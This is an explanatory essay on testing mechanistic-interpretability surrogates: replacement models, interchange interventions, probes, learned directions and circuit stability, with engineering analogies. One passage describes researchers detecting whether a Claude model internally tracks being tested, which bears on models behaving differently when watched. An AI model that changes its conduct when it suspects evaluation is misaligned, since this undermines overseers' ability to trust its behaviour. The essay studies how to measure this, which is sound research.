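Cosine similarity measures agreement in direction. A normalized error also takes account of size:

error = ‖predicted change − actual change‖² / ‖actual change‖²

A surrogate that predicts no change has an error of 1. A prediction in the right direction but three times the actual size has an error of 4, even though its cosine similarity is a perfect 1.

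Ameisen and colleagues tested their replacement model on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in the model's graph for each prompt and recorded how later features responded. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of one feature on another was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs in the same order. This is good evidence that the replacement model separates important connections from unimportant ones. But rank correlation ignores the size of the effects, and the comparison used absolute values, so a predicted boost would count in the model's favour even if the feature actually suppressed the other.

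They also made the same perturbations in the local replacement model and in the network, with attention patterns frozen in both. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.8 and the normalized error about 0.4. A prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 has a normalized error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 however it is scaled, so nearly all of the error was in the direction. The discrepancies compounded over further layers. The predicted direction got worse gradually, but the predicted size became very inaccurate, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization steps are the cause, since the real network rescales its activations in response to a change and the local model does not.

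Short chains of features therefore have better support than long ones, but experiments barely test the shortest chains. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next is a fixed linear calculation, so an experiment is almost certain to confirm it. If feature A excites B and B excites C in the surrogate, the informative test is to inhibit A and measure the effect on C.

One of their case studies comes close to a numerical prediction. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the surrogate shows one path that works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as the separate paths would suggest, and the last digit became 8, as if the model had added the 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, because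 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiment is better evidence that the paths are separate than it is for any account of how the model computes the last digit.

The strength of the intervention also matters. Ameisen and colleagues usually set features to the negative of their original values, because setting them to zero often changed the output too little. In a study of how a model completes an acronym, one group of features had only a minor effect at that strength but a clear effect at five times that strength. For each group, they also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output. These choices are reasonable for testing whether a path exists, but the resulting effect can't be used to check the effect size that the surrogate predicted.

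### Swapping activations between inputs

Researchers also test explanations with interchange interventions, the swaps used to train the InterpBench networks. The researcher copies chosen activations from a run on a source input into a run on a base input, and makes the same swap for the corresponding variable in a small program that serves as the explanation. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the network and the program then give the same output.

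The toy network's program computes m = x1·x2 and outputs 2·x1 + m. One hypothesis is that the neurons h1 and h2 together carry m, and another is that h1 alone carries it. With (1, −1) as the base and (−1, −1) as the source, the program predicts that taking m from the source will change the output to 2 + 1 = 3. Swapping both neurons in the network gives 3, but swapping only h1 leaves the output at 1, because h1 is zero on both inputs. Over all 16 pairs of base and source, the network's output matches the program's prediction 100 per cent of the time under the first hypothesis and 62.5 per cent under the second.

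*PLOT* (2026) notes in defining the score that what counts as the same output depends on the task. If the researcher compares only the sign of the output, the second hypothesis's score rises to 94 per cent. But swapping nothing would score 100 per cent, because changing m never changes the sign. The researcher needs to include pairs where a successful swap would change the answer.

The average also doesn't show where a hypothesis fails. All six failures above occur when the input (−1, −1) is paired with a different input. The hypothesis that h1 carries m holds for every swap among the other three inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for sets of inputs like these three, within which every swap has the predicted effect. This may give a narrower claim that holds without exceptions.

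A researcher can also swap everything outside a circuit. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post on circuits in a very small network, found several candidate circuits that scored perfectly when the author swapped the circuit itself. Swapping the rest of the network singled out one set of components, but versions of that circuit with different connections still had equal scores.

Causal scrubbing, proposed by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in 2022, uses swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a test by resampling. The hypothesis states which features of the input matter for a component, and the researcher replaces the component's activations with those from another input that shares these features. If all that matters for the toy network's hidden neurons is whether x1 and x2 agree, then replacing their values on (1,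 1) with those from (−1, −1) should not change the output, and it stays at 3. If only x1 mattered, the values from (1, −1) should also preserve the output, but it drops to 1. Passing is impressive only if the hypothesis allows many swaps. If it treats no two inputs as equivalent, each activation can only be replaced by itself, and the hypothesis passes automatically.

### Whether the network uses what a probe reads

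A linear probe picks out a direction d in the space of activations. To find out whether the network uses the property that the probe reads, a researcher can erase that direction or steer along it:

erasing: h′ = h − (d·h)·d

steering: h′ = h + α·d

Here d has length 1 and α sets the strength. If the network uses the property, the output should change as expected for that property.

The toy network's probe for x1 + x2 reads the difference h1 − h2, but the output layer uses the sum. On the input (1, 1), erasing the probe's direction changes the neurons from 2 and 0 to 1 and 1, and the output stays at 3. Steering along that direction raises one neuron by as much as it lowers the other, so it doesn't change the output either.

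Trained networks can behave in the same way. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a language model in which a linear probe could detect a text's moral framing, although the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. The direction that encoded the framing was almost at right angles to the direction that determined the verdict. A network may carry such information because it was in the input or because it helps with some other output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists amnesic probing as one response to this gap between what a network encodes and what it uses. The method erases a property and measures the consequences.

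A network may still use a property even if erasing it has no effect, because a backup path can compensate or a second copy may lie in another direction. If erasing the property does change the network's behavior, the cause may be the loss of something correlated with it. Erasing a random direction shows how much damage any erasure does, but it doesn't rule out that a correlated property caused the effect.

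Šekrst and Geld describe a case where an intervention had the predicted effect but left doubt about what the internal state represented. Natural language autoencoders translate an activation into an English description and the description back into an activation. Anthropic researchers used them to detect whether a Claude model suspected that it was being tested. Steering the model and making the prompts more realistic both moved this measure in the expected direction. This shows that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. But a state that responds to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would behave in the same way, so the experiments do not establish that it is a belief about being tested. Experiments with clumsy, artificial-looking prompts from real users could separate these explanations.

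Their main complaint is that these autoencoders are trained to count a description as successful if the activation can be reconstructed from it. Suppose a description says that the activation occurs on words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough for the reconstruction, in which case the second half could be false without lowering the score. Testing the second half requires changing the activation and seeing whether the model delivers bad news more bluntly.

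### States that the network never reaches

Copying h1 from the input (1, 1) into a run on (−1, −1) gives both of the toy network's hidden neurons the value 2. No input produces both values together, because x1 + x2 can't be positive and negative at once. The resulting output of 1 may therefore reveal little about how the network normally works.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions commonly move activations away from their natural distribution. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce a point outside any region except a box aligned with the axes. They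 also examined three popular methods, including sparse autoencoders and learned swaps, and all three had this effect.

Grant and colleagues say that this does not make the methods invalid. The shift is harmless if later layers don't respond to it. Erasing the probe's direction in the toy network gave the neurons the values 1 and 1, which also never occur, but this was harmless because the output layer depends only on their sum. The same shift would matter to a claim about what each neuron contributes. A shift is harmful when the unnatural state activates a normally inactive path or changes behaviour that the researcher isn't measuring.

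They propose an extra training term that keeps the swapped activations close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the term reduced the shift from natural activations without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. They present this as a first step, and even a small shift can still be harmful. A researcher who doesn't retrain anything can at least report how far the altered activations lie from those on ordinary inputs.

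### The dispute over learned directions

Researchers often don't know which part of an activation to swap. Distributed alignment search finds it by training a direction until swapping along it makes the network give the answer that the program predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warn in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that training can find a direction that produces this answer by activating a normally dormant pathway.

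Their example is a network with three hidden units. Given a number x, it sets the units to

a = x, b = 0, c = x

and outputs 2·b + c, which equals x. Unit a has no connection to the output, and b is always zero. The signal travels through c. Now run the network on 1 and swap in values from a run on 5, but only along the direction that weights a and b equally. The swap moves both units by the same amount, half of the difference in a, so a becomes 3, b becomes 2 and c stays at 1. The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the researcher had swapped c. The disconnected unit supplied the difference between the inputs, and the dormant unit supplied the influence on the output.

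Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They trained directions to carry the order of the two names and measured how much of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each swap removed. A value above 100 per cent means that the model on average prefers the wrong name:

| Location in layer 8 | Whole activation swapped | Learned direction swapped | Disconnected part removed from the direction |
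|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when the researchers removed the part that the next weight matrix maps to zero, whereas the residual stream direction kept most of its effect. They accept the residual stream direction as faithful, partly because of other experiments. They also consider whether the MLP layer might instead contain two directions that carry name order and cancel each other out, but they find this implausible because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair.

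Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about the network. They mainly argue that the test also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, swapping along c gives 5, but after they remove the part of c that doesn't affect the output, the swap gives only 1.8.

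That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction unscaled. Swapping along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the direction to that length gives 5 again. Wu and colleagues suggest in a footnote that rescaling would make the test perform worse, but that is wrong in this example. Even with rescaling, the test can't distinguish the two directions here, because the direction through a and b also gives 5 after the same treatment. The output of this network depends on only one direction, so removing everything else always leaves that one. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between genuine and illusory directions is artificial in this network, since rotating the coordinates exchanges them. The evidence for an illusion therefore has to come from GPT-2, where the units belong to separate components and can't be rotated into one another so freely.

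Wu and colleagues also doubt the GPT-2 evidence. The learned MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 46.7 per cent shift in the logit difference is significant even if the answer stays the same, because several components usually share a signal and three such shifts would change the answer. The logit shift can be used to test whether a direction makes a small contribution to the answer, and the share of changed answers to test whether it controls the answer. In another experiment, on recalling facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues are right that such a direction needs testing on separate pairs.

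Tanyel and Ayvaz examine why part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole, as in the table. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. So if swapping the whole activation moves the output by 1 and swapping one part moves it by 3, swapping the rest must move it by −2. Training that rewards a larger effect will favour such a part, even if it doesn't isolate the concept any better.

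In six small language models, learned directions had a significantly larger effect than whole-activation swaps at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. In one film review, swapping the whole activation at the word "cherished" produced 9 per cent of the change that switching the entire review would cause, while the learned direction produced 86 per cent. With the attention patterns held fixed, the learned direction's effect fell to about 9 per cent, so most of the excess came from changing the attention patterns at later positions.

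Changing the training goal removed most of the excess. At the last state before the output, directions trained in the usual way typically had between 1.6 and 3 times the effect of the whole activation, depending on the model. Directions trained to match the whole activation's effect were within about 3 per cent of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore recommend reporting the whole activation's effect beside any learned direction's. If the whole activation has no effect at some place in the network, they advise against treating a learned direction's effect there as evidence that the network uses that place.

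This check catches the MLP direction in GPT-2, but it would also raise a question about the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept. It would miss the direction in their original example, because swapping all three units also gives 5. Unit b exposes that direction, because it is 0 on every input but 2 after the swap.

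## Checking whether a different explanation fits equally well

Makelov and colleagues built a three-unit network in which swapping activations along either of two quite different directions gave the same output. A researcher who had tried only one direction might have published it as the explanation. After a surrogate passes its tests, the researcher still has to look for other surrogates that would pass them too.

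Rival explanations can remain for two reasons. One is non-identifiability, which means that incompatible explanations fit equally well however much data of the same kind the researcher collects. The other is variance, which leaves the choice uncertain with the data at hand, though enough data would single out one explanation. Suppose an engineer models a system as y = a·b·u, where a and b are unknown gains in series. If the true gains are 2 and 3, then a = 1 and b = 6 fit every measurement just as well. Measurement noise also makes the product uncertain, but a longer recording brings its estimate closer to 6. Since no recording of u and y can determine a, the engineer has to measure the signal between the two gains to find it.

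### How engineers handle each problem

Engineers often describe a plant with a state-space model, which has a list of internal variables x as well as an input and an output:

rate of change of x = A·x + B·u, y = C·x

Multiplying the internal variables by any invertible matrix T gives a new model with the matrices T·A·T⁻¹, T·B and C·T⁻¹. *Coordinate Transformations and State-Space Models*, a set of lecture slides, proves that the relation between input and output stays the same. Since T can be chosen in infinitely many ways, infinitely many models fit the same data equally well.

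An exercise in the lecture notes *State Space Realizations* shows how different two such models can look. The new variables are z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x2:

| | Original model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of the first variable | x2 | −2·z1 + u |
| Rate of change of the second variable | −2·x1 − 3·x2 + u | −2·z1 − z2 + u |
| Output | x1 | z1 − z2 |

In the original model each variable influences the other, but in the new model z1 influences z2 and z2 doesn't influence z1. An engineer therefore can't tell from measurements of u and y whether the influence runs both ways. The engineer can safely report the eigenvalues of A, here −1 and −2, which determine how quickly disturbances die out, because they are the same for every T. To say anything about the individual variables, the engineer needs outside knowledge, for example that x1 is a position and x2 a speed.

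Engineers express variance by reporting a standard error for each coefficient. They can also fit one model to each half of the recording and check that each model lies within the other's confidence region. The System Identification Toolbox manual page *merge (idmodel)* describes a formal version of this check. The function combines fitted models and returns a number that follows a chi-squared distribution if the two models estimate the same parameters. For a single coefficient, such a statistic is the squared difference between the estimates divided by the sum of their squared standard errors. If the halves give 0.50 and 0.57, each with a standard error of 0.02, the result is 6.1. It would exceed 3.8 by chance only 5 per cent of the time, so either something changed between the halves or the model is wrong.

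A model can give the same estimates on both halves of the data without being identifiable. A fitting program that always starts from a = 1 will return b = 6 on both halves, although a = 2 and b = 3 fit just as well.

### Two pathways to the same output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through non-identifiability in its two-pathway network, where nodes A and B both copy the input X and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit keeps some of the nodes and holds the others at zero. If X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, each circuit gives the wrong output on the following share of inputs:

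| Circuit | No intervention | A held at 1 | A held at 0 | B held at 1 | B held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| {A} | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| {A, B} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without interventions, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all fit the network perfectly. Preferring smaller circuits rules out {A, B}, the only one that still fits under the interventions. It leaves {A} and {B}, and there is no reasonable basis for preferring one over the other, because swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged.

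Intervening on A alone is enough to find the right explanation. Holding A at 1 rules out {B}. Holding A at 0 rules out {A}, which predicts an output of 0 even though the real output still follows X through B.

The paper also proves that adding questions never enlarges the set of perfect candidates, provided at least one candidate answers them all correctly. It recommends a narrower class of candidates for probes and other purely predictive methods, and more varied interventions for networks with redundant pathways.

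### Counting the explanations of small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tried to list every possible explanation of networks with a handful of neurons, which nobody can do for a language model. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. The average circuit had 536 consistent sets of labels, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total.

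That total probably overstates the number of different mechanisms. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does. The neuron does the same thing under either label.

A second search is harder to dismiss, because it used interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where swapping activations always had the effect one of the algorithms predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

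As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. The circuit counts are lower bounds, since Méloux and colleagues skipped the densest circuits. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not give a unique answer either.

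Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because fewer neurons were idle. Language models perform many tasks but also have many components, so the small networks don't show which would affect the number of explanations more. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone. Each can be attached to the intact earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many.

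More demanding tests do reduce the number of candidates. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post in the series "Which Circuit is it?", studies similar small networks. Swapping everything outside the circuit left only one set of neurons, as described earlier, but versions with different connections still scored equally. This is probably because the test swaps the activations of neurons, and all these versions contain the same neurons. The post suggests examining the weights instead. Cutting individual connections in the full network might also separate some of these versions.

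### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

Interchange interventions need a map from the network's activations to the variables of the proposed algorithm. Researchers usually restrict the map to be linear, for example a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They prove that a perfect map then exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

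- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The toy network f = 2·x1 + x1·x2 shows why. Its four inputs produce four different internal states, so a map can work like a lookup table. One table translates each state into the pair x1 and x1·x2, lets the researcher swap the product, and translates the new pair back into the state that gives the right output. This result perfectly supports the explanation that the network computes the product at that point. Another table translates the same states into x1 and x2, and its results support just as perfectly the explanation that the network has only copied its inputs so far. Both tables work for either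 wiring of the hidden neurons.

Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps. Their first network received four items and had to decide whether the first pair matched, whether the second pair matched, and whether those two answers were the same. Two proposed algorithms fitted the early layers much better than the third layer when the maps were linear, which looked like evidence about where the network computes the comparisons. But both algorithms fitted every layer almost perfectly when the maps were flexible. A flexible map also reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights.

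Sutter and colleagues fitted a simple algorithm for the indirect object task to Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm checks the order of the names and picks one accordingly. Flexible maps reached 100 per cent on held-out prompts even in models with random weights. A random network still passes on information about its input, so a powerful map can extract the names' order and do the missing computation itself. In the 410-million-parameter model, a flexible map was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained.

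The theorem covers any algorithm, but the trained maps did not fit every one. An algorithm that copies the first of the four items stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps still being too small.

Restricting the maps to linear ones makes the test informative again, but the test can then miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly. Probes raise the same problem, and the same control helps. A researcher can also fit the map to random networks and report how much better it does on the trained network.

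### Components with backups

Redundancy can also mislead a researcher who ranks components by the effect of removing each one. Suppose a primary component adds 1 to the output, and a backup adds 0.9, but only when the primary is off. Switching off the primary then lowers the output by just 0.1. If the researcher holds the backup at its original value of zero, switching off the primary lowers the output by 1.

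Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the effects of two groups of heads in GPT-2's indirect object circuit, the name movers and the backup heads that take over when researchers disable them. The usual scoring method gave the name movers an effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74, which suggests that the backups matter more. Holding other heads at their original values reversed the order, with 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

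Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the heads they hold fixed "witnesses". Researchers rarely know in advance which heads to hold fixed, so the method averages over many random sets of them. It also removes components in groups, which reveals a backup when it is in the same group as the component it backs up.

The usual score predicts the effect of disabling the name movers and letting the network compensate. The new score is closer to what the name movers contribute while the network runs normally. Neither is wrong, but a paper that reports only one should make clear which. The backups score 0.74 with the name movers intact, which suggests the backups aren't purely dormant in normal operation.

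### How much circuits vary with the data

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured the variance of circuit discovery. They studied the indirect object, greater-than and subject-verb agreement tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Their main method was attribution patching with averaged gradients. They drew 100 new datasets by bootstrap resampling, which picks prompts at random from the original dataset and allows repeats. They then reran the whole circuit search on each dataset.

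The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. If each circuit has 20 connections, an overlap of 0.8 means they share about 18, and an overlap of 0.56 means about 14.

| What changed between runs | Mean overlap | Mean overlap on the five combinations common to all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.75 |
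| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

The last column, calculated from their detailed results, gives the fairer comparison, because they did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts.

Méloux and colleagues read this as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual connections. But bootstrap resampling is supposed to imitate drawing new data, so it is odd that it changed the circuits so much more than new data did. On the indirect object task in Llama 3.2 1B, the bootstrap circuits also disagreed with the network on 66 per cent of prompts, compared with 15 per cent for circuits from the new datasets. The two experiments probably differed in something else, such as the number of prompts.

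They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap under bootstrap resampling is at least 0.8. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their bootstrap results, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 passes, with a mean overlap of 1.00, and that circuit consists of a single connection.

Changing the settings could alter a circuit even more. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one version of the method found a circuit of 28 connections and another found one of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections (an overlap of 0.086), although each disagreed with the network on about 20 per cent of prompts. On the indirect object task, circuits of six and nine connections shared only one (an overlap of 0.071). Both of those circuits were wrong on most prompts, so their small overlap shows that the method is unreliable there, but it is weak evidence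 that several good explanations exist.

Some of the variation comes from the network itself. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small and found that its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average. With the fast gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Even then, averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the uncertainty to about a tenth of the average effect, which is small for a connection with a clearly large effect. But many connections have similar effects, so a small error can change which of them are included in the explanation.

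Circuits from different runs could have a low overlap even if they share a stable core. Suppose every run finds the same ten important connections and picks ten more at random from thirty that are nearly tied. Two runs then share about 13 of their 20 connections, so their overlap, the number of shared connections divided by the number found in either run, is about 0.5.

GPT-2's greater-than circuit shows signs of such a core. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 versions of the circuit by varying the data and settings, and only 464 of the network's 32,491 connections appeared in any of them. In their frequency table, four connections appear in more than 80 per cent of the versions and seven in more than 70 per cent, though a caption puts the number above 80 per cent at seven. They did not report whether these few connections can perform the task on their own, which would be the natural next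 test.

Counting how often each component appears can also miss essential parts. In the two-pathway network, a method that always returns a smallest perfect circuit might return {A} in half of the runs and {B} in the other half. Neither node would appear often enough to join the core, yet the network needs at least one of them. Before dropping an unstable component, a researcher should check whether another tends to appear when it is absent.

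### When a set of explanations is enough

If several explanations survive every test, a researcher can report all of them, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. For the two-pathway network before any interventions, the correct result would then be "either pathway suffices". In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

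Some questions can be answered without settling on a single explanation. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks work in the same way without saying what that way is. They make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, so the same explanation should still apply. If one network's internal activations are as similar to the other network's as to those of its own variants, the two networks probably share an explanation.

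Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks built to run six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count duplicates. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the indirect object task, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two families, which agrees with earlier circuit studies. However, models in a family also share training data and design, which could by themselves make their activations similar. The method also depends on knowing which components lie outside the circuit, and that is uncertain if the circuit is unstable.

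A set of explanations is enough when all its members lead to the same answer to the question that matters. All the state-space models of a plant predict the same output for every input, so an engineer who only needs predictions can use any of them. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} also predict the same output for every X, but they differ on how to switch the behaviour off. {A} implies that disabling A would do it, {B} implies that disabling B would, and {A, B} implies that both must be disabled. Anyone who plans to edit the network needs to find out which is right first, and can do so by disabling A and then B.

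## Deciding which tests each kind of surrogate must pass

The tests a surrogate must pass depend on what its author claims for it, and few claims require every test. For example, someone who only wants to predict the two-pathway network's output has no reason to disable A or B.

| Test | Probe: "the information is present" | Probe as an alarm | Linear proxy | Circuit | Replacement model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
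| New data of the same kind | required | required | required | required | required |
| Data of a different kind | useful | required | useful | useful | required |
| Free run | beside the point | beside the point | beside the point | required | required |
| Patterns in the residual | useful | useful | required | required | required |
| Limits on complexity | required | beside the point | useful | required | useful |
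| Null networks | required | beside the point | beside the point | useful | useful |
| Changes inside the network | beside the point | useful | beside the point | required | required |
| Search for rival explanations | beside the point | beside the point | useful | required | useful |

Every surrogate needs a test on new data, because researchers fit or select it on a sample, and it may capture only patterns peculiar to that sample.

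A researcher who claims that a network contains some information also needs to limit the probe's complexity, since a large probe can memorize labels. The researcher must also compare the results with those from null networks, because even random layers pass on much of their input. The claim doesn't need to be tested with interventions, because it would be true even if the network ignored the information.

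If a company runs the same probe on live traffic to flag requests for malware, the probe can be as complex as the company can afford, and it doesn't matter whether a probe on a random network would do equally well. But it has to work on the requests people actually send, including attempts to evade it, and at the rate at which bad requests actually occur. So it must be tested on data that differs from its training data.

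A linear proxy must also pass residual analysis, because a pattern in the residual can reveal an effect that the proxy gets wrong, such as the product it misses in the toy network.

A circuit must pass the most tests because researchers usually claim the most about circuits. It must reproduce the behaviour when the rest of the network is ablated. The researcher has to check the errors prompt by prompt, because overshoots and undershoots cancel in an average, and limit the circuit's size, because the whole network is a perfectly faithful circuit. The researcher also has to change parts of the network to test whether they do what the explanation says. Searching for rivals is necessary if the researcher calls the circuit "the" mechanism, but not if the claim is only that these components are sufficient.

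Researchers use a replacement model to study new prompts of their choosing, so it must work on unfamiliar text. Its local version matches the network by construction, so researchers must also test the model in a free run and report how much of the output depends on error terms. Interventions show whether features that influence one another in the model also do so in the network.

Barez and colleagues set priorities by method rather than by claim. They recommend evaluating every method on attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability, so a probe would undergo intervention tests whatever its author says about it. A probe used only as an alarm doesn't need those tests, because an alarm can detect something without helping to cause it. But human interpretability is a good addition to the engineers' tests for any surrogate that a person will read.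 To measure it, people predict the network's behaviour on new inputs with and without the explanation, and the score is the difference in their accuracy.

### Accepting a model that fails a test

Barez and colleagues concede that thresholds for passing may lack theoretical grounding. The proposed minimum overlap of 0.8 between circuits, for example, is a convention. Statistical significance does not solve this problem, because almost any surrogate fails a significance test given enough data.

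Ljung takes the threshold from the model's intended use. If a model error model shows that a simple model is wrong, the engineer may still keep it, provided the error is harmless for that use, and delivers the error bounds along with the model. His plant with lags of 1 second and 0.05 seconds shows how this works. Suppose the simple model has the first lag exactly right and leaves out the second. Its error, as a share of its own response, depends on how fast the input changes:

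| Cycles per second | Error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 10 | 95% |

A long enough experiment will refute this model, but an engineer can still use it to design a controller that acts no faster than 0.1 cycles per second. Other users can see from the table that the model may not suit their purpose.

The toy network's proxy 2·x1 can come with a similar statement: "The error is x1·x2, which always has size 1 and never changes the sign of the output. The proxy is not suitable for predicting the effect of x2."

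For a circuit, the statement also has to specify the ablation. With invented numbers, it might read:

"This circuit of 20 heads accounts for the choice between two names in the 15 sentence templates tested, when all other heads are held at their averages over prompts with three different names. It chooses the same name as the network on 98 per cent of prompts. Its logit difference is within 1 of the network's on 90 per cent of prompts and within 3 on 99 per cent, with the largest errors when the repeated name comes first. Readers can use the circuit to predict which name the network prefers, but not how strong the preference is or what happens when someone removes a head."

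A circuit's error in the logit difference can change the choice of name only if it is at least as large as the network's own logit difference. A researcher can therefore accept an error of 1 where the network's logit difference is 4, but not where it is 0.5.

### Two published cases

The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small passes some of the required tests. It scored 87 per cent in free run, although the score depends on the ablation used, and interventions confirm that its name-mover heads matter. But its errors vary widely between prompts, about a fifth of its connections are unnecessary, and automatic searches return different connections when the data change.

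The evidence supports the claim that, on average across prompts of this kind, the 26 heads together produce most of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name, and the name movers contribute to it directly. It does not support calling the circuit complete or minimal, or using it to explain the answer to one particular prompt.

A narrower claim about the same task has stronger support. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of chosen heads at the last token with their outputs on a second prompt that called for the other name. A swap succeeded if the model then preferred the second prompt's answer. They tried all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts, and found a set of three heads that succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. No single head or pair did, even among all 144 heads. In five models that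 shared GPT-2 small's design and differed from one another only in random seed, two heads were enough. This is compatible with a circuit of 26 heads, because the three heads may only pass on an answer that earlier heads have worked out.

The place-coordinate probe on Pythia-160m has fewer tests to pass. It worked on new places and slightly beat its null networks in the final layers. These results support the claim that the activations contain linearly readable information about location, though most of that information is already in the embeddings. The null networks shared those embeddings, so comparing against them doesn't show whether training put the information there. It probably did, because a random embedding would give an unfamiliar name an arbitrary vector. The claim that the network's layers build a map of the world fails, and the probing experiment didn't test whether the network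 uses the coordinates.

### From averages to guarantees

A surrogate can pass every test in the table and still fail badly on an input that nobody tried. Engineers who need a guarantee can use set-membership identification. They assume only a limit on the size of the disturbance, without assigning it probabilities, and keep every model consistent with the measurements.

Suppose y = b·u + e, where the disturbance e always lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If u = 1 gives y = 0.55, b must lie between 0.45 and 0.65. If u = 2 gives y = 0.9, b must lie between 0.4 and 0.5. Both measurements together restrict b to between 0.45 and 0.5, so for u = 4 the engineer can guarantee an output between 1.7 and 2.1, including the disturbance. If another measurement left no possible value of b, either the form of the model or the assumed limit on e would be wrong. The guarantee depends on that limit being correct,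 and a cautious limit makes the guaranteed range wide.

For a network, the limit would have to apply to the surrogate's error, and no finite number of tests can establish it for untested inputs. But the researcher has the network's weights and can try to prove a limit from them.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation is that the head attends mostly to large numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The list 63, 62, 62, 62 is therefore a hard case, because the three 62s together draw almost as much attention as the 63.

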